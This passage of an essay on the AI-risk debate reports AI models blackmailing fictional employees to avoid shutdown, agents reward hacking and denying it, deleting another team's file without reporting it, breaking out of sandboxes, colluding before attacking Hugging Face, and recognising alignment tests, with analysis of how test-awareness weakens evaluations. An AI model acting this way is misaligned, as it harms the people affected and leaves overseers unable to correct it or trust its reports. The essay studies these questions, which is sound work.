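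Safety-focused people have two good answers to this. First, they made some of their predictions before there was evidence for them. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself, whatever its goal. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other companies often did the same. This doesn't establish that Omohundro's explanation was right, since the models may have been imitating characters from fiction, but he made a prediction that could have failed. Second, an AI doesn't need alien motives to be dangerous, since human dictators have been dangerous with entirely human ones.

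The other answer is that before superintelligence exists, both theories predict much the same thing, AI that usually behaves well and sometimes doesn't. If that makes predictions of doom untestable for now, the prediction that people will be able to keep correcting AI as it gets smarter is untestable too. But Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than their opponents need to be, and putting the risk close to 100% requires a theory that has already passed difficult tests. Someone who puts it at 10% can admit that the evidence is thin.

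### Amodei's doubts about first principles

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects both the view that AI will simply do as people ask and the view that it will inevitably seek power. He thinks people who hold the second view mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. In more than a decade of building AI systems, he has often seen tidy predictions about what models will learn turn out wrong.

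He thinks the pessimists wrongly assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In his account, models first absorb a vast range of humanlike characters from the text they learn to predict, and later training mostly selects among these characters. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently took this as a sign that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company find flaws in its tasks, so cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad. This result would be hard to deduce from a general theory of goals.

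Amodei thinks a model with a strange character could be as dangerous as one that plans to seek power. It might take moral ideas to an extreme and decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or treat the world as a video game that it has to win. He also doubts that good AIs could reliably restrain bad ones, because companies use similar training methods, so their models may all fail in the same way. He wants developers to train models on explained principles and a good character, look inside them for hidden problems, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong. He also wants laws to cover companies that won't do this. If people do all this, he thinks the odds of avoiding these dangers are good.

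Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei doesn't engage with the pessimists' actual arguments and considers only modest gains in capability. One LessWrong commenter defended Amodei against the related charge that he attacks a position nobody holds. Either way, instrumental convergence doesn't require a single goal. A family that wants a garden, a holiday and a good school has a strong reason to want more money, because money helps with all three.

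Amodei's doubt also applies to his own hopes, because if nobody can predict from first principles how a model will behave after it becomes much smarter, nobody can be sure that a good character will survive. He accepts this, which is why he wants to look inside models as well as train them. His view is a good reason to reject estimates near either zero or 100%.

### How models behaved in 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how AI models behave in its tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared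 storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

For reward hacking, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 20 models. These are some of them, with the last figure from Faisal:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
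| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Such a wide gap between models from the same industry suggests that developers' choices make a great difference, as the optimists say. But no developer wanted a model that cheats in most runs, so the results also support the claim that training produces behavior nobody intended. Even a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. In response to the tracker's launch, Cawley (2026) warned in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the same habit could matter more where the stakes are higher. That is plausible, though a model might also be more careful when more is at stake.

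In July, however, AISI ran its own tests, giving five of the most advanced models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that cheating also makes tests of ability unreliable, since a model can seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

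Some of the misconduct that summer did harm outside a test. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into companies' systems from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

By November, Anthropic was reporting much better results. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside. Mythos 5 had done so in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and Anthropic rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Barnett and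 colleagues predicted this kind of improvement, in which developers see a problem and largely fix it.

However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases, an early version tested by AISI considered that it might be in an alignment test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

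### What good behaviour in a test can show

A test is less informative when the model recognises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test. A misaligned one fails 95% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but always passes if it does.

| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
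|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 1.2% |
| Half the time | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| 96% of the time | 96.2% | 19.4% |

In the first case, a pass is strong evidence that the model is aligned. In the last, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to only 19.4%. A failed test is informative in every case, because in this example only a misaligned model fails.

The actual situation is probably better than the last row implies. A model that suspects a test can still behave well for other reasons, and even a perfectly aligned model would notice an artificial scenario. Suspicion also helps a misaligned model only if it can tell tests from real use. If it suspected a test almost everywhere, it would have to behave well almost everywhere, at least until it found convincing proof that a situation was real.

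But there is some evidence that models do behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Amodei, researchers at Anthropic altered the internal workings of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it became more misaligned. Developers can use the same technique to make tests more trustworthy. They can also monitor models in real use, where there are far more chances to catch a rare fault. Neither method fully addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about an AI that could defeat its monitors.

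### Why the two sides rarely persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in an earlier tournament had four months and a reward for sharing their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to examine the disagreement more closely (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

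Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

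| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

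The gap narrowed slightly, but not necessarily because of the arguments. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

The groups also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

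The sceptics and the worried experts differed mostly in how they reasoned. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried experts started from the fact that large animals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, and the break-ins of 2026 are closer to that than anything they had seen in 2023. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress since then. But both groups already expected very capable AI this century, so faster progress alone needn't change the sceptics' minds about control.

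A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found a similar split. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

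The clusters overlapped more than this suggests. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Many of the experts didn't know basic ideas in the safety debate. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than people, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

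That explanation is weaker than it first appears. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, which could explain some of that correlation. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their views. The response rate was about 10%, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The sceptics in the institute's project are a better test, because they spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and could explain them well. Their median estimate still rose by only 0.02 percentage points.
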